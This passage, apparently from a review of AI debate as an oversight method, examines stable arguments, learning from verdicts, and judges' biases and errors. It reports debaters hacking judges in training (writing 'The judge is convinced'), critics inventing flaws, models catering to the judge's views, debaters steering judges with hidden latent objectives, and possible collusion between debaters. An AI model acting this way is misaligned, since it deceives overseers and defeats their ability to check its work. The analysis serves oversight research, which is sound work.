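For some stable problems, the judge may need only one debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives rules for a single debater whose reasoning relies on human judgements. According to Li and colleagues, these rules work if the conclusion would stay the same even if a small fraction of the judgements were wrong, or if the judgements have a special algebraic structure. The rules also require the whole calculation to be fixed at the start, whereas in a debate Alice can build the tree as she goes.

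### Questions that are likely to be stable

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that stability is likely wherever people weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and legal disputes. For example, the conclusion that a drug works usually doesn't depend on one trial out of fifty. Mathematical proofs lack this stability because one false step invalidates the whole proof. The paper suggests that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and debate only the remaining claims.

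A developer can test a belief tree for the same property. Suppose a root claim starts at even odds and has twelve independent signs below it, each of which doubles the odds if true and halves them if false. If a debater says that nine are true and three are false, the odds are 2⁶, or 64. At least three of the nine would have to be wrong to bring the odds back to even, so checking one of the nine at random would then find an error at least a third of the time. With seven true and five false, the odds are 4 and a single error would bring them back to even, so a credence of 0.80 in the root claim can rest on a fragile argument.

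Many of the questions that matter most for safety look unstable. "This program has no back door" is false if a single line contains one, even if every other line is harmless. The contract in the 2024 paper has the same difficulty, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. Sometimes another kind of evidence helps. Instead of arguing that every line is correct, the program's author could present many overlapping tests, so that no single test is decisive. Such tests can reasonably show that a program usually works, but they are much weaker evidence against a back door that opens only for one secret input.

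An argument can also be stable even if its rule for combining subclaims is a bad one. If all 99 papers share a faulty method, a majority of them can support a false claim. Checking one paper will reveal this only if the checker recognises the fault.

### Learning from the verdicts

A game in which honest players win is useful only if the players can learn to play it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study what happens when debaters don't know in advance which arguments the judge will accept. They doubt that future AI systems' advantage will come from solving PSPACE problems. They expect it to come mostly from facts and patterns that people haven't learned, which makes learning the central question.

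In their model, the debaters face a series of questions. For each question, one debater proposes and defends an answer, and the other argues against it. Both hear the judge's verdict but never the correct answer. The measure of success is how few of the proposed answers are wrong.

The number of wrong answers depends on the opponent's goal. Suppose the opponent tries to minimise the number of debates it would lose in the worst case. In that case, the proposer always has the right answer and an argument nobody can refute, so the opponent loses every debate whatever it says and has no reason to argue well. In one constructed example, this goal leaves at least a quarter of the answers wrong on average, however long the series of debates is. Lechner and colleagues recommend counting only the defeats that the opponent could have avoided. The same example then produces at most 1.5 wrong answers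 on average in the whole series.

Even with this goal, opposed debaters can do much worse than cooperative ones. In another example, a proposer with the right answer may lose because it can't know which of two arguments the judge will accept, so winning is a poor guide to being right. Opposed debaters can get half the questions wrong, but debaters who work together to find the truth make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues take this as a reason to explore cooperative training. But like the earlier proof in favour of collaborative debate, the comparison assumes that the cooperating models are trying to find the truth, which is the behaviour a developer hopes to produce by making them compete.

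The results about mistaken judges are more worrying. Let *d* now be the number of mistakes that even the best cooperative debaters make in the worst case when every verdict is right. If *k* verdicts are wrong, then on some problems any debaters will make a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*. A learner who is told the correct answers does much better, because over a long series its error rate falls to about the rate of wrong labels.

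Lechner and colleagues also give a method that makes at most 16 × *k* × *d* mistakes on average. If *d* is 10 and the judge gets one verdict in a hundred wrong, the limit is 1.6 mistakes per question, which guarantees nothing because the method can't make more than one. The real number could be much lower, but a developer can't conclude from the theory that a judge who is right 99% of the time is good enough.

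## Biased and manipulated judges

Most of the rules in the last section assume that the judge gets the disputed claim right when she finally looks at it. Real judges make mistakes, and the harm from a mistake depends on whether a debater can predict it.

Two judges who are each right 80% of the time can make different kinds of errors. The first makes random errors, so she has an 80% chance of being right about any claim each time she reads it. If she judges the same claim five times, without remembering her earlier verdicts, and goes with the majority, she is right 94% of the time. The second makes systematic errors. She always misjudges the same fifth of claims, so judging every claim five times still leaves her at 80%. A developer can detect the first judge's errors by asking her the same question twice, because she will contradict herself 32% of the time. The second judge never contradicts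 herself, so this test makes her look more reliable than the first.

The second judge is also much easier to exploit. Suppose a debater defending a false claim has ten possible arguments, and each has an independent 20% chance of fooling the judge. If her errors are random, no argument is a better choice than the others, and the debater wins 20% of the time. If her errors are systematic and the debater knows them, it wins if any of the ten would work, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. In training, the debater doesn't need to know her errors in advance, because it earns a reward whenever it uses an argument that fools her. This is how judge hacking develops. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, it went as far as producing solutions that included the words "The judge is convinced".

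### Steering the judge to her mistakes

A recursive debate protocol keeps dividing a claim until the judge can settle what is left. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that the judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. According to a summary by Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and his co-authors think it is crucial how well the judge does on the worst claims a debater could lead her to, not just how well she does on average.

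A judge's accuracy can be much higher on randomly chosen claims than in a debate. Suppose a true root claim depends on 1,024 claims at the bottom of the tree, all of which must be true, and the judge consistently rejects ten of them by mistake. She would score about 99% on a random sample of the bottom claims. But in the debate, the opponent chooses which subclaim to dispute at every level, so it can lead the judge to one of the ten. She rejects that claim, and the opponent wins a debate it should have lost.

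The honest debater can partly defend itself because it decides how to split the claims and can look for an argument that avoids the judge's weak points. To do that, it has to know those weak points about as well as its opponent does. A developer could also let a program pick the path at random, so that the judge's ten mistakes would decide only about 1% of debates. But catching a false claim would then take many more debates, as with the random checks in the last section.

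Systematic errors also build up when a judge updates a belief tree, while random ones partly cancel over a long debate. If she overrates every statistical argument by a factor of 1.5, five worthless ones for the same claim multiply its odds by 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 and raise her credence from 0.50 to 0.88. Even if a program does the arithmetic correctly, this error carries through to the root of the tree.

AI judges seem to err more often by accepting wrong solutions than by rejecting right ones. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, accepting wrong solutions accounted for at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of 20 combinations of models and format. In one set of 982 debates, the judge accepted a wrong solution 13.5% of the time and rejected a right one 3.4% of the time. These figures depend partly on how many solutions were wrong, but a solver trained on such verdicts would gain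 more from sounding right than from avoiding unfair rejection.

Making the judge more sceptical of solutions could correct this bias, but it would also let critics exploit her scepticism. Critics in the same study invented flaws in 0.8 to 1.7% of puzzle debates and 3.0 to 10.7% of programming debates, though no training had rewarded them for it.

### When more judges help

Several judges help to the extent that they make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models that judge whether answers are correct, gives a formula for this. If each of *K* judges errs with probability ε, and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the variance of the panel's combined error is

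ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*.

If the correlation between judges' errors, ρ, is 0, the average of five judges' scores has a fifth of the variance of one judge's score. If ρ is 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the variance only as much as averaging 1.7 independent judges would, and no panel can do better than two independent judges. The best three-judge panel in the study was right 89.61% of the time, while its best member alone was right 89.55% of the time at a third of the cost.

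A debater who looks for weaknesses makes the problem harder. Suppose each judge consistently falls for 20% of arguments, and the judges' weaknesses are independent. The debater can choose from 10 or 100 arguments and knows which ones work.

| Jury | Arguments that fool a majority | Debater wins with 10 to choose from | Debater wins with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 89% | over 99% |
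| Three different judges | 10.4% | 67% | over 99% |
| Seven different judges | 3.3% | 29% | 97% |
| Seven judges with the same weaknesses | 20% | 89% | over 99% |

With a diverse jury, fewer false arguments can win, which helps a lot against a debater that can try only a few. But a debater can try thousands of arguments during training, so the jury only slows judge hacking, unless its members have so little in common that hardly any argument fools most of them.

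Voudouris and colleagues suggest on theoretical grounds that diverse juries may reduce the risk. They leave open how a jury should use its members' confidence, what kind of diversity it needs, whether the judges should talk to each other, and whether people and AI models should serve together. Carro and colleagues' results on groups of judges bear on all four questions, but their debaters argued for assigned statements and had no chance to learn the judges' weaknesses. The study also didn't test voting by panels of different models, the arrangement that does best under the formula.

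### Judges who talk to each other

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had judges discuss a question before deciding. Each judge first answers alone. In every later round, the judges read all the earlier answers and write new ones. They stop when they agree. If they reach the limit on rounds without agreeing, the majority decides.

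Hu and colleagues present a proof that the outcome is more accurate than an immediate majority vote. They assume that each judge interprets the question in some way and that the right interpretation makes a right answer more likely. They also assume that at least one judge starts from the right interpretation and that the judges' answers are independent given the interpretation. The last assumption may fail, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, if judges copy each other or share strong biases, which a debater would look for.

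One good start also seems unlikely to be enough. In their model, a judge combines the others' answers by multiplying likelihoods. If one answer favours the right interpretation by three to one and two answers each favour a wrong one by three to one, the product favours the wrong one by three to one, and the discussion would move everyone towards the mistake.

The experimental results are mixed. The table shows accuracy on reasoning questions from the BIG-Bench collection and on LLMBar, a test of whether a judge can pick the better of two replies.

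| Judge model | BIG-Bench: vote | BIG-Bench: discussion | LLMBar: vote | LLMBar: discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.8% | 71.1% | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 76.6% | 72.2% | 66.2% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.8% | 74.0% | 60.3% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.5% | 82.3% | 77.8% | 81.8% |

Discussion did better in six of the eight comparisons, but most of the gains are small compared with the margin of error of 2 to 3 points on each figure. The largest difference is Llama's loss of nearly 8 points. In *SLMJury*, where judges decided only whether an answer was correct, the best discussion scored 87.04%, slightly below the 87.81% its strongest member scored alone. All these models are small or old by now.

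Hu and colleagues also propose ending the discussion early. They estimate the judges' accuracy after each round and stop when the estimate has barely changed for two rounds. The method counts correct verdicts, so it needs questions with known answers. It also can't distinguish judges who have settled on the truth from those who have settled on the same mistake.

### Order, length, tone and sincerity

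Some biases concern how a debater presents a case. The 2025 paper *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* compared alternating with simultaneous turns and found that alternating turns significantly favoured the second speaker.

Running each debate in both orders can remove the bias from speaking order, but a developer who wants a credence has to combine the odds from the two runs rather than average the credences. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.80, or odds of 4, and speaking second multiplies a debater's odds by 5, the judge reports 0.95 in one order and 0.44 in the other. The average of these is 0.70, which is too low. Multiplying the odds, 20 and 0.8, and taking the square root gives the correct odds of 4.

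Swapping the debaters' order doesn't correct a bias that favors the same debater in either position. For example, AI judges prefer long answers, which experimenters usually control for with word limits. Judges may also favor a confident or aggressive tone. In the training experiments described earlier, critics started using harsh language and solvers started using capital letters, which suggests that these helped them. But those experiments didn't vary the tone while keeping the argument the same, so they don't show how much the tone helped. A developer could test this by having a separate model rewrite both sides in the same neutral style and comparing the verdicts before and after, provided the rewriting doesn't lose part of the argument.

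The 2025 paper also tested whether the debaters' beliefs matter. Most experiments treat "lying" as defending the wrong answer, but a model that defends a wrong answer it believes is making an honest mistake. The experimenters used subjective questions and measured each model's beliefs beforehand. They described to the model a judge who held the opposite view and let the model choose a side. Models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. They were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, but their arguments against their own beliefs got higher quality ratings in direct comparisons.

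If models' beliefs are mostly true, the extra persuasiveness of sincere arguments should help the judge, but where both debaters share a popular misconception, it would make the judge more likely to accept it. The experiment used subjective questions, which have no agreed answers, so it can't show which effect is larger. The result on quality suggests a risk in building a tree from ratings of argument strength, as some of the systems described earlier do, because a high rating may go to an argument the debater didn't believe. The models' tendency to cater to the judge's opinions is a reason to assign positions to the debaters, or at least to hide those opinions from them.

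### Rules of evidence

Courts have dealt with persuadable judges for centuries. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, which in Bayesian terms means its likelihood ratio is not 1. Courts normally admit relevant evidence, but they can exclude it if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion, wasted time or needless repetition substantially outweighs its value.

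This exception makes sense only for people who misjudge some kinds of evidence. A perfect Bayesian would never need it, because she would give weak evidence a ratio close to 1. Suppose the correct ratio for an argument is 1.2, but the judge always treats arguments of that kind as worth 5. From a starting credence of 0.50, she should reach 0.55 but reaches 0.83. If she never hears the argument, she stays at 0.50, which is much closer to 0.55.

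Debates could have similar rules. A developer could train debaters to avoid certain kinds of argument, or have a separate model remove them before the judge reads the transcript. The banned kinds could reasonably include repeated points, quotations that don't match the source, and remarks about what the judge already thinks.

But the model that screens the arguments becomes another judge, and debaters can learn to get around it or to have their opponent's best points thrown out. Rules can also exclude only the tricks that somebody has already noticed, and legal rules grew out of long experience with human jurors, while AI judges may have different weaknesses. Copying the whole legal system would be a mistake, because some exclusions, such as the privilege that protects conversations between lawyers and clients, serve purposes other than finding the truth.

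### Honest arguments that steer the judge

The dangers so far all involve a wrong verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can win honestly, with accurate statements, and still influence what else the judge believes. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true, but also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Many sets of true evidence would prove the bridge unsafe, so the debater picks one that hints at neglect.

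Holland and colleagues describe such a debater as having a task objective, winning, and a latent objective, which is any other goal it pursues through the debate. It looks for the strategy that best serves the latent objective while still winning often enough. It has more freedom to pursue the latent objective when there are more ways to win.

Even a debater that names only correct answers can pass on extra information. In another of their examples, a searcher looks through a list for a marked entry, and any marked entry is a correct answer. Three quarters of the marked entries are in the second half of the list if a hidden hypothesis is true, and one quarter if it is false. With a random search, an answer from the second half has a likelihood ratio of 3 for the hypothesis. If the searcher looks in the second half 70% of the time when the hypothesis is true and 30% of the time when it is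 false, the ratio rises to 7, even though every answer is still correct.

They then prove results about the version of doubly-efficient debate that handles uncertain steps. One debater reports a probability for each step of a long computation, and the opponent can stop the debate and ask the judge to check a report that looks wrong. Both debaters estimate these probabilities from samples, so the check has to tolerate small errors. A debater can therefore make every report slightly too high if a hidden hypothesis is true and slightly too low if it is false.

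The tolerance depends on how sensitive the computation is to small errors. With the lowest sensitivity the theorem covers, the debater can shift each report by up to 1/2,400 with almost no effect on its chance of winning. The transcript's information about the hypothesis grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until there is nothing left to reveal. With a shift of 1/2,400, reaching that point takes on the order of 2,400² steps, or about six million.

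A person reading the transcript wouldn't notice such small shifts, let alone change her mind because of them, though another AI system that knew what to look for might notice them. The theorem is about how much a transcript reveals, even if no reader works it out, so it doesn't show that a human judge would end up with false beliefs. The bridge example is closer to that danger, but it is an illustration, not an experiment.

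Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge the average error over a run of reports as well as the error in a single report. With a window of 256 steps, this catches constant shifts of the size that the single-report check had to allow. In their theorem, an honest debater with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one that uses detectable shifts wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work as the window grows. A debater could still escape detection by alternating high and low reports in a prearranged pattern, which would keep the average error close to zero, and Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied.

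### Subclaims that nobody defends

A belief tree gives a debater more beliefs to manipulate, because it records a credence for every claim, while only one claim decides the debate. Suppose the tree for the bridge includes the claim that the city neglected maintenance, to which the judge assigns a credence of 0.50. The debater has photographs of ten damaged parts, all equally good proof that the bridge is unsafe. Each photograph has a 0.8 probability of pointing to neglect if the city neglected the bridge and a 0.2 probability if it didn't. The debater shows the judge one that points to neglect.

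If the judge takes the photograph at face value, her credence in neglect rises to 0.80. The correct figure is 0.53, because a debater with ten photographs could almost always find one like it. Her credence in the root claim is right either way.

The opponent would correct an error this large in a debate about the root claim, but here it has no reason to. It is arguing that the bridge is safe, and disputing what caused the damage would only draw attention to the damage. If the developer has followed the section on training and rewarded subclaims only as far as they affect the root, neither side is rewarded for getting the cause right. Debate protects the judge by giving each side an opponent who can contest its claims. When the opponent has no reason to contest a claim, as here, the judge is effectively listening to a consultant.

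The false credence does harm when a later debate reuses it. If the next debate is about whether the city should sue its maintenance contractor, and the judge starts from the old tree, she starts with the false credence of 0.80. The coherence tests would not reveal the error, because her credences are consistent with one another. The test that compares her present credence with the average of her possible later ones could reveal it, but only if the developer ran it on the subclaim as well as the root. The safest policy is to treat the credence in the root claim as the only result of a debate, and to hold a separate debate on any subclaim before using its credence elsewhere.

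Publishing the tree would let other people look for such errors. Someone with different biases might ask why one photograph counted for so much, which she couldn't do if she saw only the verdict. Reviewers don't have to check the whole tree. If a debater has distorted four of the forty credences, a reviewer who checks ten at random has a 70% chance of including at least one of the four, and the debater can't steer her away from them. She still has to recognise the distortion, which probably means asking what evidence the debater left out.

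Publishing the trees also carries risks. Debaters trained on them could learn which kinds of argument each judge overrates. Publishing a transcript exposes more readers to any information hidden in it, and Holland and colleagues suggest restricting access to transcripts as a possible defence. As a compromise, a developer could give full trees to a changing group of outside reviewers and keep the trees out of training data.

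### Debaters far more capable than the judge

In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving argued about scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. Yudkowsky has warned for many years that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal, is now chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records what they said.

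Yudkowsky and Irving started by taking turns stating beliefs that the other might reject, raising or lowering a hand to show how much they disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expects superalignment, the task of making systems far more capable than people safe, to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions as well as techniques, so refuting it would require showing not only that a debate protocol works on paper but also that developers could find good judges, test them properly and stop training when the tests failed.

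Research on debate offers support for both pessimists and optimists on the technical question. A pessimist can argue that a debater far more capable than the judge will find systematic errors that she doesn't know she makes. An optimist can reply that the opponent is just as capable and gains by warning her. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives the optimist some support. In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable debaters were no more successful at deceiving the judge, while more capable judges did better. The paper calls this promising because it suggests that a system specialised in oversight could withstand extremely persuasive ones.

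But the warning only helps if the judge understands it. In one of the programming debates, for example, the judge dismissed a correct objection about how the program handled zero. If a debater finds an error that the judge will keep making even after someone explains it to her, an equally capable opponent can't help. Nobody knows how common such errors are among the questions that would matter most.

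Another pessimistic argument is that the debaters could cooperate. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* acknowledges that its simple form of debate assumes the debaters really oppose each other, and that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge. Zero-sum rewards discourage this when it would affect the verdict, but not when the debaters share a latent objective that either can pursue without making the other lose. Two copies of one model might easily share such an objective.

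Another reason for optimism is the theoretical work by Irving and others since 2018, which tries to reduce the judge's task to a claim so small that she can hardly get it wrong. Even a small chance of error may be too high, though, when a debater can choose among thousands of such claims. Random choice, diverse juries and repeated debates may limit the damage, although each has the weaknesses described above.

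A developer can partly test a judge for bias before training any debaters. She can reward a separate model for finding claims with known answers that the judge gets wrong every time, and see how quickly it finds them. The judge isn't ready if the model finds many, but even if it finds few, a much more capable debater might find others.
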